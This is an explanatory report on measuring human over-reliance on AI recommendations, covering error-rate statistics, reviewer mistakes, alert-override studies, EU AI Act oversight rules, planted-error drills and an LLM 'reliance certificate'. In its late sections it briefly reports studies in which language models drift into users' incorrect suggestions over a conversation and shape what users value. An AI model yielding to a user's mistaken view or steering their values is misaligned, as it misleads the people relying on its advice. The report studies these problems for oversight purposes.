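A random sample of 2,000 episodes sounds large, but if the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time, only about 100 of them contain an incorrect recommendation. If doctors accepted 30 of those 100, the 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 100) = 0.09

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 39 percent. The reviewers don't know in advance which 100 episodes matter, so they have to review all 2,000. At five minutes each, that takes one reviewer 167 hours.

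Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points would require about 320 incorrect recommendations, which would take about 6,500 episodes to collect. More accurate tools are harder to audit because they produce fewer incorrect recommendations. A tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time produces only 20 in 2,000 episodes, which gives a margin of 20 points. One way to get more is to plant incorrect recommendations.

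Most audits sample too few episodes to rate individual doctors. A doctor with 100 episodes in the sample will have seen about five wrong recommendations, and accepting two of them instead of one raises the share accepted by 20 percentage points.

The formula also treats the 100 episodes as independent, which they aren't if the same few doctors handled them. Suppose ten doctors each encountered ten errors, and five of them accept 10 percent of errors while the other five accept 50 percent. The margin is about 8 points for these ten doctors, but about 15 if the hospital wants to predict what other doctors would do. The auditor should therefore calculate the margin by resampling doctors rather than individual episodes, and report how many doctors and how many kinds of error the result depends on.

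### When the reviewers are wrong

Because the tool is rarely wrong, even a few mistakes by reviewers can greatly distort the accepted-incorrect rate. Suppose the tool reads 10,000 X-rays, each with two possible answers. The tool is right 95 percent of the time, the reviewers' reference answer is right 97 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The reviewers will correctly grade 485 of the tool's 500 errors as incorrect, but they will also misjudge 3 percent of its 9,500 correct recommendations, or 285. So 37 percent of the 770 recommendations they grade as incorrect were in fact correct.

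Doctors accept nearly all of those 285, as they should. If they accept 97 percent of correct recommendations and 30 percent of incorrect ones, the measured rate is

(285 × 0.97 + 485 × 0.30) / 770 = 55 percent

An audit could report that doctors accept most of the tool's errors when they really catch 70 percent of them.

| Reference answers that are right | Recommendations graded incorrect | Share of these that were correct | Measured accepted-incorrect rate |
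| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 500 | 0% | 30% |
| 99% | 590 | 16% | 41% |
| 97% | 770 | 37% | 55% |
| 95% | 950 | 50% | 63.5% |

An auditor who knows how accurate the reviewers are can calculate the true rate from the measured rate, but a small error in the assumed accuracy can change the result greatly. Suppose the true rate is 30 percent, the measured rate is 49 percent, and the reviewers are right 98 percent of the time. An auditor who assumes they are right 97 percent of the time will calculate a true rate of 13 percent.

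A second review is safer. In a sample of 2,000, the first reviewers would grade about 154 recommendations as incorrect, but 57 of those would actually be correct. The hospital can send the 154 to new reviewers, mixed with other cases so that the reviewers don't know which ones are being rechecked. If the new reviewers are as accurate as the first and make their mistakes independently, both sets will grade about 96 recommendations as incorrect, of which fewer than two will actually be correct. The measured rate is then 31 percent.

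The assumption that readers make independent errors is doubtful. In the 18-pathology study, the first two readers disagreed on 4.74 percent of cases. If they had been choosing between two answers, with equal skill and independent errors, each would have been right about 97.6 percent of the time, and having a third reader settle the disagreements would have raised the accuracy of the reference to 99.8 percent. But if two readers miss the same faint fracture, they agree, so the error can't be detected from their agreement rate.

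Mistakes that reviewers share with the tool lower the measured rate instead. Suppose 400 of the tool's 500 errors are obvious and doctors accept 20 percent of them, while the other 100 are subtle and doctors accept 70 percent. The overall rate is again 30 percent. If the reviewers repeat all 100 subtle errors and make no others, they will find only the obvious ones and report 20 percent. Their reference answers would be right on 99 percent of X-rays, the same accuracy that gives 41 percent in the table.

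### Reviews of medication alerts

The most experience with auditing real decisions comes from medication warnings like those in Seoul. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Depending on the study, doctors overrode 46.2 to 96.2 percent of warnings, and reviewers judged 29.4 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate.

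Much of this variation comes from what the warnings were about. Reviewers found 63.4 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate for drug allergy warnings, and 0 to 95 percent for warnings about interactions between drugs. In a study by Nanji and colleagues that the review includes, 92 percent of allergy overrides were appropriate, but only 12 percent of overrides of kidney-related warnings were. A hospital's overall percentage of appropriate overrides therefore depends heavily on its mix of warnings.

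Most of these studies sampled only warnings that doctors had overridden. Park and colleagues also sampled warnings that doctors had apparently accepted. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse used the patient's record to judge both the warning and the doctor's response.

| | Doctor accepted | Doctor overrode | Reviewers couldn't judge the response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning appropriate | 13 | 15 | 0 |
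| Warning inappropriate | 8 | 340 | 6 |

A review of the overrides alone would have found 340 of 355 justified, or 96 percent. But doctors overrode 15 of the 28 appropriate warnings, a rejected-correct rate of 54 percent. Because 93 percent of all the warnings were inappropriate, doctors who had learned to dismiss them were nearly always right to do so. With only 28 appropriate warnings, the 54 percent figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

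The reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.47 for the warnings and 0.28 for the doctors' responses. Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree often, if nearly every case gets the same verdict. Two reviewers who each approved 92.4 percent of responses, the overall figure in this study, would have a kappa of 0.28 if they agreed on about 90 percent of cases. But they would still disagree on about 10 percent, and only 6 percent of responses were finally counted as inappropriate, so different reviewers might easily have halved or doubled that count. This is a good reason to publish the rate based on each reviewer's answers along with the consensus rate.

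Poly and colleagues report much higher kappas, from 0.79 to 0.97. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which examined warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, reports a kappa of 0.93. Its reviewers applied written criteria to 300 overrides, two thirds of them from a group with especially frequent overrides. The reviewers knew that the sample might include doctors who often overrode warnings, but not how often any particular doctor did, which helped keep a doctor's override rate from biasing their judgments. Written criteria make reviewers consistent, but the reviewers can still all be wrong if the criteria are bad.

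The criteria in these studies often depended on the doctor's stated reason for the override, such as "will monitor" or "patient has tolerated this before". Reviewers checked the reasons against patients' records and guidelines, so most of the studies measured whether an override was defensible. Only five of the 23 looked at whether patients suffered adverse drug effects.

### Override rates and review times

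Most organisations have no reviewed sample and watch the override rate instead. The hospital's doctors override 6.35 percent of the tool's recommendations and catch 70 percent of its errors. Doctors who overrode 6.35 percent at random would catch only about 6 percent of its errors, but an organisation watching only the override rate couldn't tell the two groups apart.

It can set a limit if the hospital knows how often the tool is wrong on its own patients. When doctors override less often than the tool errs,

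accepted-incorrect rate ≥ 1 − override rate / error rate

If the tool is wrong 5 percent of the time and doctors override 1 percent of its recommendations, they must be accepting at least 80 percent of its errors, even if every override is correct. A sudden change in the override rate is also worth investigating, because it may follow a software update, a change in the patients or a new group of staff.

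Review times have a similarly limited use. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that experts could check time stamps for signs of inattention, but note that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias. If a doctor confirmed the tool's answer one second after opening the file, and nothing suggests that the doctor saw the X-ray elsewhere, the time stamp is good evidence that the doctor breached the process standard, because one second is too short to study both views.

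Short times are much weaker evidence of bad decisions. The clinicians in the ear-image experiment typically took three seconds per image and still rejected most of the AI's wrong advice. Long times don't prove that the doctor was careful, either. A log of which images the doctor opened is more informative than the total time, though it can't show how closely the doctor looked.

Override rate and time per case both become worse measures of reliance once they are targets. *Adoption Telemetry* warns that people who know their AI use is being measured can use it just for show. Staff whose manager expects a 5 percent override rate or at least 30 seconds per case can meet either target without thinking any harder about the recommendations.

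### What EU law requires

The amended Article 14 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers of high-risk systems to supply them in a form that enables the people overseeing them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on AI. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output. For some biometric systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control. The article sets no acceptable level of over-reliance, doesn't require anyone to measure it, and doesn't mention under-reliance.

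Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a notice about automation bias shouldn't be enough on its own, because Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective. They also point out that the provider designs the screen, while the organisation using the system controls workload, training and staffing, all of which affect how much people rely on it. Article 26 requires that organisation to assign oversight to competent, trained people but doesn't mention automation bias. They think it should be read as including a duty to make staff aware of that bias.

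As of December 2026, neither article applies yet to high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, in areas such as education and criminal proceedings, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The technical standards that should spell out the requirements are also late. By October 2026, only one, on quality management, had appeared, and the rest were still in development.

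Organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to keep logs for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. That may be too short for an audit, because a hospital that kept only the minimum and audited once a year would no longer have the logs for half of the year's recommendations.

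## What do planted errors reveal that ordinary records cannot?

A planted error is an incorrect recommendation that someone inserts on purpose to see whether people catch it. Planting errors avoids two problems with auditing ordinary records: accurate tools make few errors, and reviewers don't always recognise them. The hospital with the wrist-fracture tool could take 100 old X-rays for which later scans had settled the diagnosis, attach a wrong reading to each, and mix them into the doctors' work. It would know which of these recommendations were wrong before any doctor saw them.

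The hospital has to know the correct reading of an X-ray before it plants a wrong one. If it reversed the tool's readings of new X-rays, and the tool had misread 5 percent of them, then 5 of every 100 planted "errors" would be correct readings.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that a record of acceptances doesn't show whether people checked carefully or just rubber-stamped. Planting an error can test whether the checking works.

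The hospital can also choose at random which doctors see the wrong reading of an X-ray, which see the right one and which see none. Differences between the groups measure the effect of the advice, because all the doctors read the same X-ray. Ordinary records rarely allow this comparison, since the AI tool normally gives everyone the same reading.

### Running a reliance drill

Hunter and colleagues propose the reliance drill, in which an organisation deliberately makes a working AI system perform worse and checks whether people still follow it. Their main example is a clinic where AI drafts replies to patients' emails and doctors edit or send them.

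The organisers choose a mistake that is serious enough to matter and hard enough to notice that it tests the doctor's attention. In the email example, any error that could harm a patient's health qualifies, because doctors rarely make such errors themselves. If nobody can say how much accuracy is worth giving up for speed, the organisers can plant mistakes of different severity and see which ones doctors leave in.

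An unannounced drill during ordinary work is the most realistic kind and the most dangerous. Hunter and colleagues would run one only if the organisers were confident they could stop it before it did harm, which is harder when decisions are urgent or irreversible. For nuclear command and control, they would allow drills only in a training environment. In the email example, the software can block sending during a drill, and doctors can suspend drills when a patient needs an urgent reply.

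During the drill, perhaps one email in 1,000 contains a planted error, and the organisers flag any doctor who tries to send it. They then check for harm, repair any they find and debrief the doctor, partly so the doctor doesn't conclude that the AI is useless. A doctor who fails once gets a warning, and one who fails repeatedly might be sent on a training course. If failures are widespread, the work might be redesigned or the AI removed.

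Hunter and colleagues call a flagged doctor only "potentially" over-reliant. The qualification is important because a single accepted error can't show that the doctor would have done better alone. The emergency doctor whose best policy was to always follow the wrist tool would fail every drill. One failure is also weak evidence of a doctor's general habits. A doctor who catches 90 percent of planted errors still has a 65 percent chance of missing at least one error in ten drills.

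Hunter and colleagues have proposed a trial but have no results yet. About 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 difficult questions without AI, with AI, or with AI and one or two planted errors followed by feedback. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would count the questions that more students answered correctly without AI than with it. But if the AI made no difference, chance alone would put the unaided students ahead on nearly half of the questions, so the count would mean much only for comparing the two groups with AI.

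### Fake weapons in airport baggage

Airports have used planted cases for years. Because baggage screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, many airports use software that inserts X-ray images of weapons into the images of passengers' bags. The fake weapons keep screeners alert and give them feedback on their performance. Airports also use the detection rate to identify weak screeners, and many require them to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

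Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied an airport where screeners detected 88 percent of the fake threats. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images. About 34 percent looked unrealistic, either because of a visual fault, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or because no attacker would hide a weapon that way.

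Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how many real threats screeners would catch. The unrealistic images can explain only a limited part of the overstatement. Even if screeners detected all 34 unrealistic images in every 100, they must also have detected 54 of the other 66, or 82 percent. But real weapons might be better hidden than those in any of the fake images.

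The detection rate may still rank screeners correctly, since those who detect more fakes also do better on a separate certification test. Similarly, planted AI errors could help a hospital compare two interfaces, as long as doctors see the same errors with both, even if the detection rates overstate how often doctors catch natural errors.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring how much time AI saves, also warns that planted errors can overstate how often errors are caught. The study was meant to compare planted errors with natural ones, but the AI that drafted its documents made no natural errors in 140 attempts. A hospital with a longer record could show doctors errors that its tool had actually made, but only those that its reviewers had found.

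### Fake phishing emails

Hunter and colleagues model their drills partly on phishing simulations, in which organisations send fake scam emails to their own staff and record who falls for them. The results of these simulations depend heavily on the email used. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues studied ten fake emails sent to 19,789 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. Only 1.8 percent of recipients clicked the link in an email about their Outlook password, but 30.8 percent clicked the one about vacation policy. If a hospital planted a different kind of error each month, its accepted-incorrect rate could rise or fall as sharply even if its doctors had not changed.

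The simulations are also a weak form of training. The researchers randomly assigned employees to see either training material or an ordinary error page after clicking. Those in the training groups failed only 1.7 percentage points less often on average, perhaps because over half of the training sessions lasted ten seconds or less.

Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, found that phishing training backfired. They followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and showed half of them a training page whenever they fell for a fake email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, compared with 2,155 in the other half. Of those who remembered the page, 43 percent said it had made them feel safe. A doctor who accepts a planted error and learns that it was a drill might similarly conclude that someone is catching the AI's mistakes.

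*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that phishing training helped, but attributed the benefit to regular reminders of the threat, because employees rarely read the training material. If reliance drills work the same way, the courses that Hunter and colleagues propose for people who keep failing the drills may add little.

Repeated failures are also hard to interpret. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) analysed 17 phishing simulations at a university. Employees who clicked in one simulation clicked in the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who hadn't clicked. The researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeated clicking reflects lasting differences between people, although an effect at the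 top of that range would account for about two thirds of the 10.8-point gap. This increase largely disappeared when the page appealed to emotion, explained mental shortcuts or urged people to report suspicious emails.

### Wrong advice in experiments

Experimenters often include incorrect advice on purpose. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, the supposed AI gave the wrong category for 12 of the 40 images in the main set. RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, gives the number of readers in each group in its press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

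| Radiologists | Readers | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, the three groups rated about 2.4, 3 and 5.5 of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms correctly. On the rest, radiologists may sometimes have rejected the wrong suggestion but chosen another wrong category, since the scale has several.

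*Augmentation or erosion?* credits the experiment with strong internal validity because the same radiologists read both kinds of case. But the right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms, and the comparison includes no unaided readings. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated only half of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions correctly on their own, the wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 30 percentage points instead of 60. Dratsch suggests displaying the AI's confidence, teaching people how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. These ideas are reasonable, but the reported results don't test them.

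*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On half of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. The inexperienced readers therefore reported something suspicious in 23 readings with the AI, but they also did so in 11 without it.

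An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median sensitivity on cases where the AI had missed a cancer was 71 percent unaided and 39 percent with the AI.

The review also describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either ordinary AI suggestions or suggestions with planted errors in three of six cases. Those who saw the errors reasoned less accurately. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

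*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* tested 59 nurses and nine physicians on fictional patients. Each participant saw 21 recommendations, 11 of them deliberately wrong, and learned after each decision whether the recommendation had been right. Participants accepted 374 of 748 incorrect recommendations (50 percent) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16 percent). These counts treat 50 missing responses as rejections. Excluding the missing responses changes the rates to 52 and 13 percent.

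Feedback did not seem to make participants more likely to reject wrong recommendations. They accepted the first wrong one, which came after four correct ones, 28 of 68 times (41 percent). They accepted later wrong ones 51 percent of the time, although these concerned different patients and may have been harder to judge.

Participants also gave incorrect recommendations lower trust ratings, by an average of about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that the averages don't show whether anyone recognised an error before accepting the advice. The difference could arise because participants rejected more of the incorrect recommendations, and people presumably give low ratings to advice they reject. If they rated accepted advice 2.3 points higher than rejected advice, whether or not it was correct, that alone would produce the difference.

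Whether these participants relied on the AI too much depends on how often it is wrong. They made the right choice in 66 percent of cases, and could have gained about 3 points by being more suspicious, according to a signal detection calculation from the two rates. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was right 95 percent of the time, they would be relying on it too little, because they would make the right choice in 82 percent of cases, 13 points less than if they accepted every recommendation.

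### Rare errors and vigilance

The AI was wrong in 30 percent of cases in the main set of the mammography experiment and 52 percent in the nurse study. A real tool that was wrong this often would probably not stay in use for long. Lower error rates mean less total harm, but people may be more likely to miss each error.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people missed more targets when 2 percent of images contained one than when 50 percent did. When targets were rare, people also raised fewer false alarms, decided more quickly that nothing was there, and looked at fewer objects in each image. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found a similar trade-off between misses and false alarms among people labelling images, and pooling several people's answers did not remove it. Having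 a colleague repeat the check may therefore protect less against rare errors than it seems to.

Some of this loss of vigilance is reasonable. The hospital's doctors accept 97 percent of correct recommendations and 30 percent of incorrect ones, which gives a *d′* of 2.4. Suppose they keep that ability to tell correct from incorrect advice but always choose the threshold for accepting advice that minimises total errors.

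| Recommendations that are wrong | Correct ones accepted | Incorrect ones accepted | Errors accepted per 1,000 recommendations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 94% | 20% | 59 |
| 5% | 99% | 51% | 25 |
| 1% | 99.9% | 76% | 8 |

In an experiment where 30 percent of the advice was wrong, these doctors would accept a fifth of the wrong advice. On a ward where only 1 percent was wrong, they would accept three quarters of it, and they would be right to do so if accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice were equally bad. The radiologists in the mammography experiment may not have adjusted this way, since the AI's first ten suggestions were correct and could have misled them about how often it would later be wrong.

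Planted errors also increase how often the AI is wrong. If the hospital planted one per 1,000 of its 20,000 X-rays a year, it would have only 20 to measure, and its estimate of a 30 percent acceptance rate would have a margin of error of about 20 points. Planting one per 100 would reduce the margin to about 6 points. At that rate, planted errors would barely change the frequency of errors if the tool is already wrong on 5 percent of X-rays, but would double it if the tool is wrong on 1 percent. The hospital might then be measuring vigilance that its own drills had created. This extra vigilance can be useful while the drills continue, and it is the main reason airports use fake weapons.

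### Passing by rejecting everything

A doctor who rejects every AI recommendation will pass any test made up only of planted errors. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* therefore argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. A hospital can do this by mixing planted errors with correct recommendations on cases of similar difficulty.

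Correct recommendations are so common that a small increase in how often doctors reject them can outweigh a large improvement in catching errors. Suppose drills reduce the share of incorrect recommendations the hospital's doctors accept from 30 to 20 percent, but raise the share of correct ones they reject from 3 to 4 percent. With 1,000 incorrect and 19,000 correct recommendations a year, the doctors would catch 100 more errors but reject 190 more correct answers. The drills would be worthwhile only if accepting an error was at least 1.9 times as bad as rejecting a correct answer.

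In the phishing study by Lain and colleagues, about half of the 7,191 emails that employees reported outside the simulations were harmless, and another third were spam. These reports did little damage because software filtered them, leaving staff to check about 1.5 emails a day. A hospital has no comparable filter for correct diagnoses that its doctors reject.

### Deceiving doctors and protecting patients

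A drill deceives doctors through a tool their employer asks them to use. Hunter and colleagues worry that staff may become anxious if they could be tricked at any moment, and that some may turn to unmonitored AI tools. Ho and colleagues cite studies of phishing simulations that found stress and fatigue from too many warnings, though other studies found that employees liked the exercises. The favourable evidence came from people who volunteered to be interviewed, so it may miss those who resented the exercises most.

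Telling staff that drills will happen, but not when, removes some of the deception. The Californian health system did this with its simulations. The warning makes drills less realistic, because people who expect a test may check more carefully, but staff in a hospital that runs drills regularly will soon know about them anyway.

Patients need stronger protection because they don't work for the hospital and may never learn of the drill. If the planted error concerns a current patient, the software has to stop the decision as soon as the doctor accepts the error, so the hospital can't find out whether the doctor or a colleague would have noticed it later. Using old X-rays avoids the danger to patients. Reading 200 a year at five minutes each would take about 17 hours of doctors' time.

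The health system also assured employees that their results would not affect their jobs, whereas airports can stop screeners from working. Screeners see fake weapons often enough to produce a meaningful detection rate. Under Hunter and colleagues' proposal, a doctor who sends 50 emails a day would see one planted error a month, which is far too few to base a decision about their job on.

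## What can be measured when there is no agreed right answer?

An accepted-incorrect rate needs a reference answer, such as a later scan that shows whether a wrist was broken. But suppose a hospital manager asks a chatbot whether to spend a grant on more nurses or a new scanner. Experts may disagree about this, even after the hospital has spent the money.

### Where accept-or-reject breaks down

The manager's question is partly about values. No laboratory test can settle how important shorter waits for scans are compared with better care on the wards. An auditor can record that the manager followed the chatbot's advice, but can't grade the advice as correct or incorrect, so RAIR, RSR and the accepted-incorrect rate are all undefined.

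Long answers can also be partly right. The chatbot might write a two-page memo with accurate costs, an outdated staffing figure and no mention of maintenance. Ibrahim and colleagues ask what a researcher should record if someone accepts an AI's argument but not its recommendation, or vice versa. A chatbot may also give arguments for both options and recommend neither.

In a conversation, the AI can shape the question itself. Perhaps the manager first asked how to reduce deaths after surgery, and the chatbot turned that into a choice between nurses and a scanner. The manager's "first judgement" about that choice would already reflect the AI's influence. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, reviewers check transcripts for signs of this, such as an AI telling users what they should value or prioritise instead of helping them clarify their own values.

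Users influence the AI too. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) tested 17 language models on three sets of medical questions, presenting the possible answers over several turns. The models became more likely to adopt an incorrect suggestion as the conversation went on. An AI's apparent recommendation may therefore be the user's own mistaken idea.

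### A certificate for one recommendation

Standards of warrant based on expected accuracy don't help if nobody can measure accuracy. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) instead consider how wide a range of circumstances a recommendation holds up in. They call this its epistemic warrant, adapting the philosophical idea that a belief is more secure if it would still have been true in slightly different circumstances.

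Nobody can observe warrant directly, so Vardi and Sedoc estimate it with a "reliance certificate". They ask a language model to choose between two options, then vary the question and record whether the model's choice changes. The table applies their four tiers of tests to the manager's question.

| Tier | What changes | Example | Queries in the study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: Repetition | Nothing | The same question again | 10 |
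| 1: Equivalent rewording | Only the wording | The scanner comes first, or the question asks which option is worse | About 4 |
| 2: Narrower contexts | The case becomes more specific | A children's hospital | 8 |
| 3: Wider contexts | The case becomes broader, or a related one replaces it | Any health service | 8 |

The first tier at which the model reverses its choice determines the grade.

| Grade | Rule | What the manager should do next |
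| --- | --- | --- |
| No Warrant | A reversal in tier 0 or 1 | Find out whether there is any basis for the recommendation |
| Conditional Warrant | The first reversal is in tier 2 | Find out which narrower case applies |
| Basic Warrant | The first reversal is in tier 3 | Avoid applying the recommendation more widely |
| Strong Warrant | No reversals | Rely on it, unless the stakes call for more checks |

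A recommendation can still be sound in general even if the model reverses it in a narrower context. If the model recommends nurses for hospitals in general but a scanner for hospitals whose only scanner is failing, the manager knows to check whether their hospital is in that situation.

A single reversal is enough to lower the grade, so a stray answer can make it too low. If a recommendation deserves Strong Warrant but each of the 30 queries has an independent 5 percent chance of producing a stray answer, it would receive that grade only 21 percent of the time (0.95³⁰). The certificate also records the number of reversals, so a user can at least tell one from ten. Asking too few questions can make the grade too high, because the queries may miss the context that would change the answer.

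The grade also depends on which contexts count as reasonable, a term that Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave undefined. Someone determined to find a reversal could ask about a hospital with no working scanner. Vardi and Sedoc had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, generate the contexts, and used all of them for tiers 2 and 3 without screening. They suggest that organisations could add their own.

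### Validating the grades

To check whether the varied questions were of the intended kind, Vardi and Sedoc first showed 18 people a sample of 24, each next to its original. Most participants classified 23 of them as intended. This confirms that the "narrower" questions were narrower, but not that they described cases worth considering.

A second test used 40 questions in ten sets of four. Each set had one question for each of the four expected grades, which were assigned in advance. Experts wrote five of the sets and reviewed the other five, which the researchers had written. For all six models tested, the average grade never fell as the expected grade rose, and the trend was statistically significant for five of the models.

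The certificate was worse at assigning the exact grade. It matched the expected grade for 30 percent of questions with GPT-4.1 nano and 60 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol, the lowest and highest rates among the six models. Each set contains one question of each grade, so guessing or grading every question No Warrant would match 25 percent. With GPT-4.1 nano, the certificate gave No Warrant to 36 of the 40 recommendations. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it matched all ten questions that were supposed to receive Strong Warrant, but only 14 of the other 30.

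The third test compared the grades with human consensus. Vardi and Sedoc wrote 100 questions on 22 topics and had 20 to 22 people answer each one. If *n*₁ people chose one option and *n*₂ the other, then

consensus = |*n*₁ − *n*₂| / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

so an even split scores 0 and unanimity scores 1. They reasoned that people asked about laptops for students may picture different students, such as engineers or schoolchildren. If the recommendation holds for all of them, people should agree more often.

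Higher grades went with greater consensus for all seven models in this test, and the relationship was statistically significant for six. The rank correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59. The strongest accounts for only about a third of the variation in consensus, and GPT-5.6 Sol's correlation of 0.41 accounts for about a sixth.

Asking a model how confident it is takes far fewer queries than the certificate, which needs 30 extra. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence accounted for 20 percent of the variation in consensus, and adding the certificate raised this by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. With Llama 3.3 70B, the certificate added 19 points to the 16 percent explained by confidence. The certificate may therefore add less with a better model. Still, stated confidence can be badly misleading. When asked whether a musician should prefer to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750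 for a 1,000-seat one, two models reported 100 percent confidence in choices that they reversed both when asked again and when the wording changed.

### Stable and wrong

The main objection to the certificate is that a model can give the same bad advice however someone phrases the question. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model might earn Strong Warrant for every recommendation, and they suggest testing models on varied questions before using them. Such tests would expose a model that is stubborn about everything, but not one that is stubborn only about a single topic, such as hospital budgets.

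Repeating an answer is especially weak evidence that it is right when there are only two options. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) studied models that answered questions about the same chart drawn in different styles. They show that if a model's wrong answers are spread evenly over *L* alternatives, its most common answer must be right if it makes up more than 1/*L* of all its answers. With three equally common wrong answers, none can account for more than a third of the total. With only one possible wrong answer, the threshold is 100 percent, which agreement can't exceed. The certificate always offers two options, so even if one is better, perfect agreement can't show which.

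Training a model to be more consistent could make it less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban trained a model on its own most common answers, and its accuracy fell in all five runs. A developer who trained a model to improve its certificates might similarly get advice that was firmer but wrong more often.

Asking a different model is a better check than asking the same one again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined factual errors that a model repeated in all 15 further answers. Larger models made fewer errors of other kinds, but no fewer of these. Methods that look for inconsistency did about as badly as chance at detecting them, as expected, because the researchers had selected errors on which the model never varied. But when one model made such an error, a second model from another developer consistently made the same one only 9.6 percent of the time. These models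 are now old, and current ones may share more errors with each other.

*Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) notes that when a model's answer is checked repeatedly as it reasons, the answers share most of the same reasoning, so they can all be wrong together. Vardi and Sedoc's approach of querying the model in separate sessions avoids this shared reasoning, but the answers still come from a model with the same training and gaps in its knowledge.

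Human consensus doesn't resolve the objection either, because the consensus formula measures whether people agree with each other, not with the model. If a model firmly recommended an option that all 22 people rejected, the result would still count in favour of the certificate.

People can also disagree on a question that has a good answer. They split 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact for the same amount of energy, and 12 to 10 on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person. Five of the seven models received Basic or Strong Warrant on the second question. If those models' answers were right, consensus was low because people didn't know the answer, and the low consensus makes the certificate look worse than it is.

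The pre-graded questions provide better evidence. Experts had identified the better option in 30 of them, and every model recommendation graded above No Warrant matched the experts' choice. This counts against the objection, at least for questions that experts consider clear. But showing that the certificate separates good advice from bad also requires knowing how often the recommendations graded No Warrant matched, because a capable model might choose the better option nearly every time, whatever grade its recommendation received.

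A low grade is therefore more informative than a high one. If the model recommends whichever option comes first, the manager has no reason to follow its recommendation. The two options may be about equally good, as Vardi and Sedoc point out, but then following the recommendation does little harm. A Strong Warrant grade means only that the tests found no such instability.

The certificate also evaluates the recommendation, not the person's reliance on it. A hospital could compare how often its managers follow recommendations of each grade. If they followed No Warrant recommendations as often as Strong Warrant ones, they would seem not to notice which advice was fragile. Vardi and Sedoc leave to future research whether showing people the certificate improves their decisions.

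### Tracking influence on texts and conversations

For longer answers and conversations, Ibrahim and colleagues propose replacing the single accept-or-reject count with several measures. Each has an important blind spot.

| Measure | What it records | What it would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption by component | Which claims or suggestions the person kept | What the AI left out |
| Edit distance | How much of the AI's wording the person changed | Whether the meaning changed |
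| Influence across turns | How the person's position shifts during the conversation | Influence on how the question was framed |
| Checking behaviour | Whether the person opened sources or asked follow-up questions | Checks made elsewhere, or from memory |
| Later outcomes | Whether the person achieved their goal | Luck, and goals that the AI changed |

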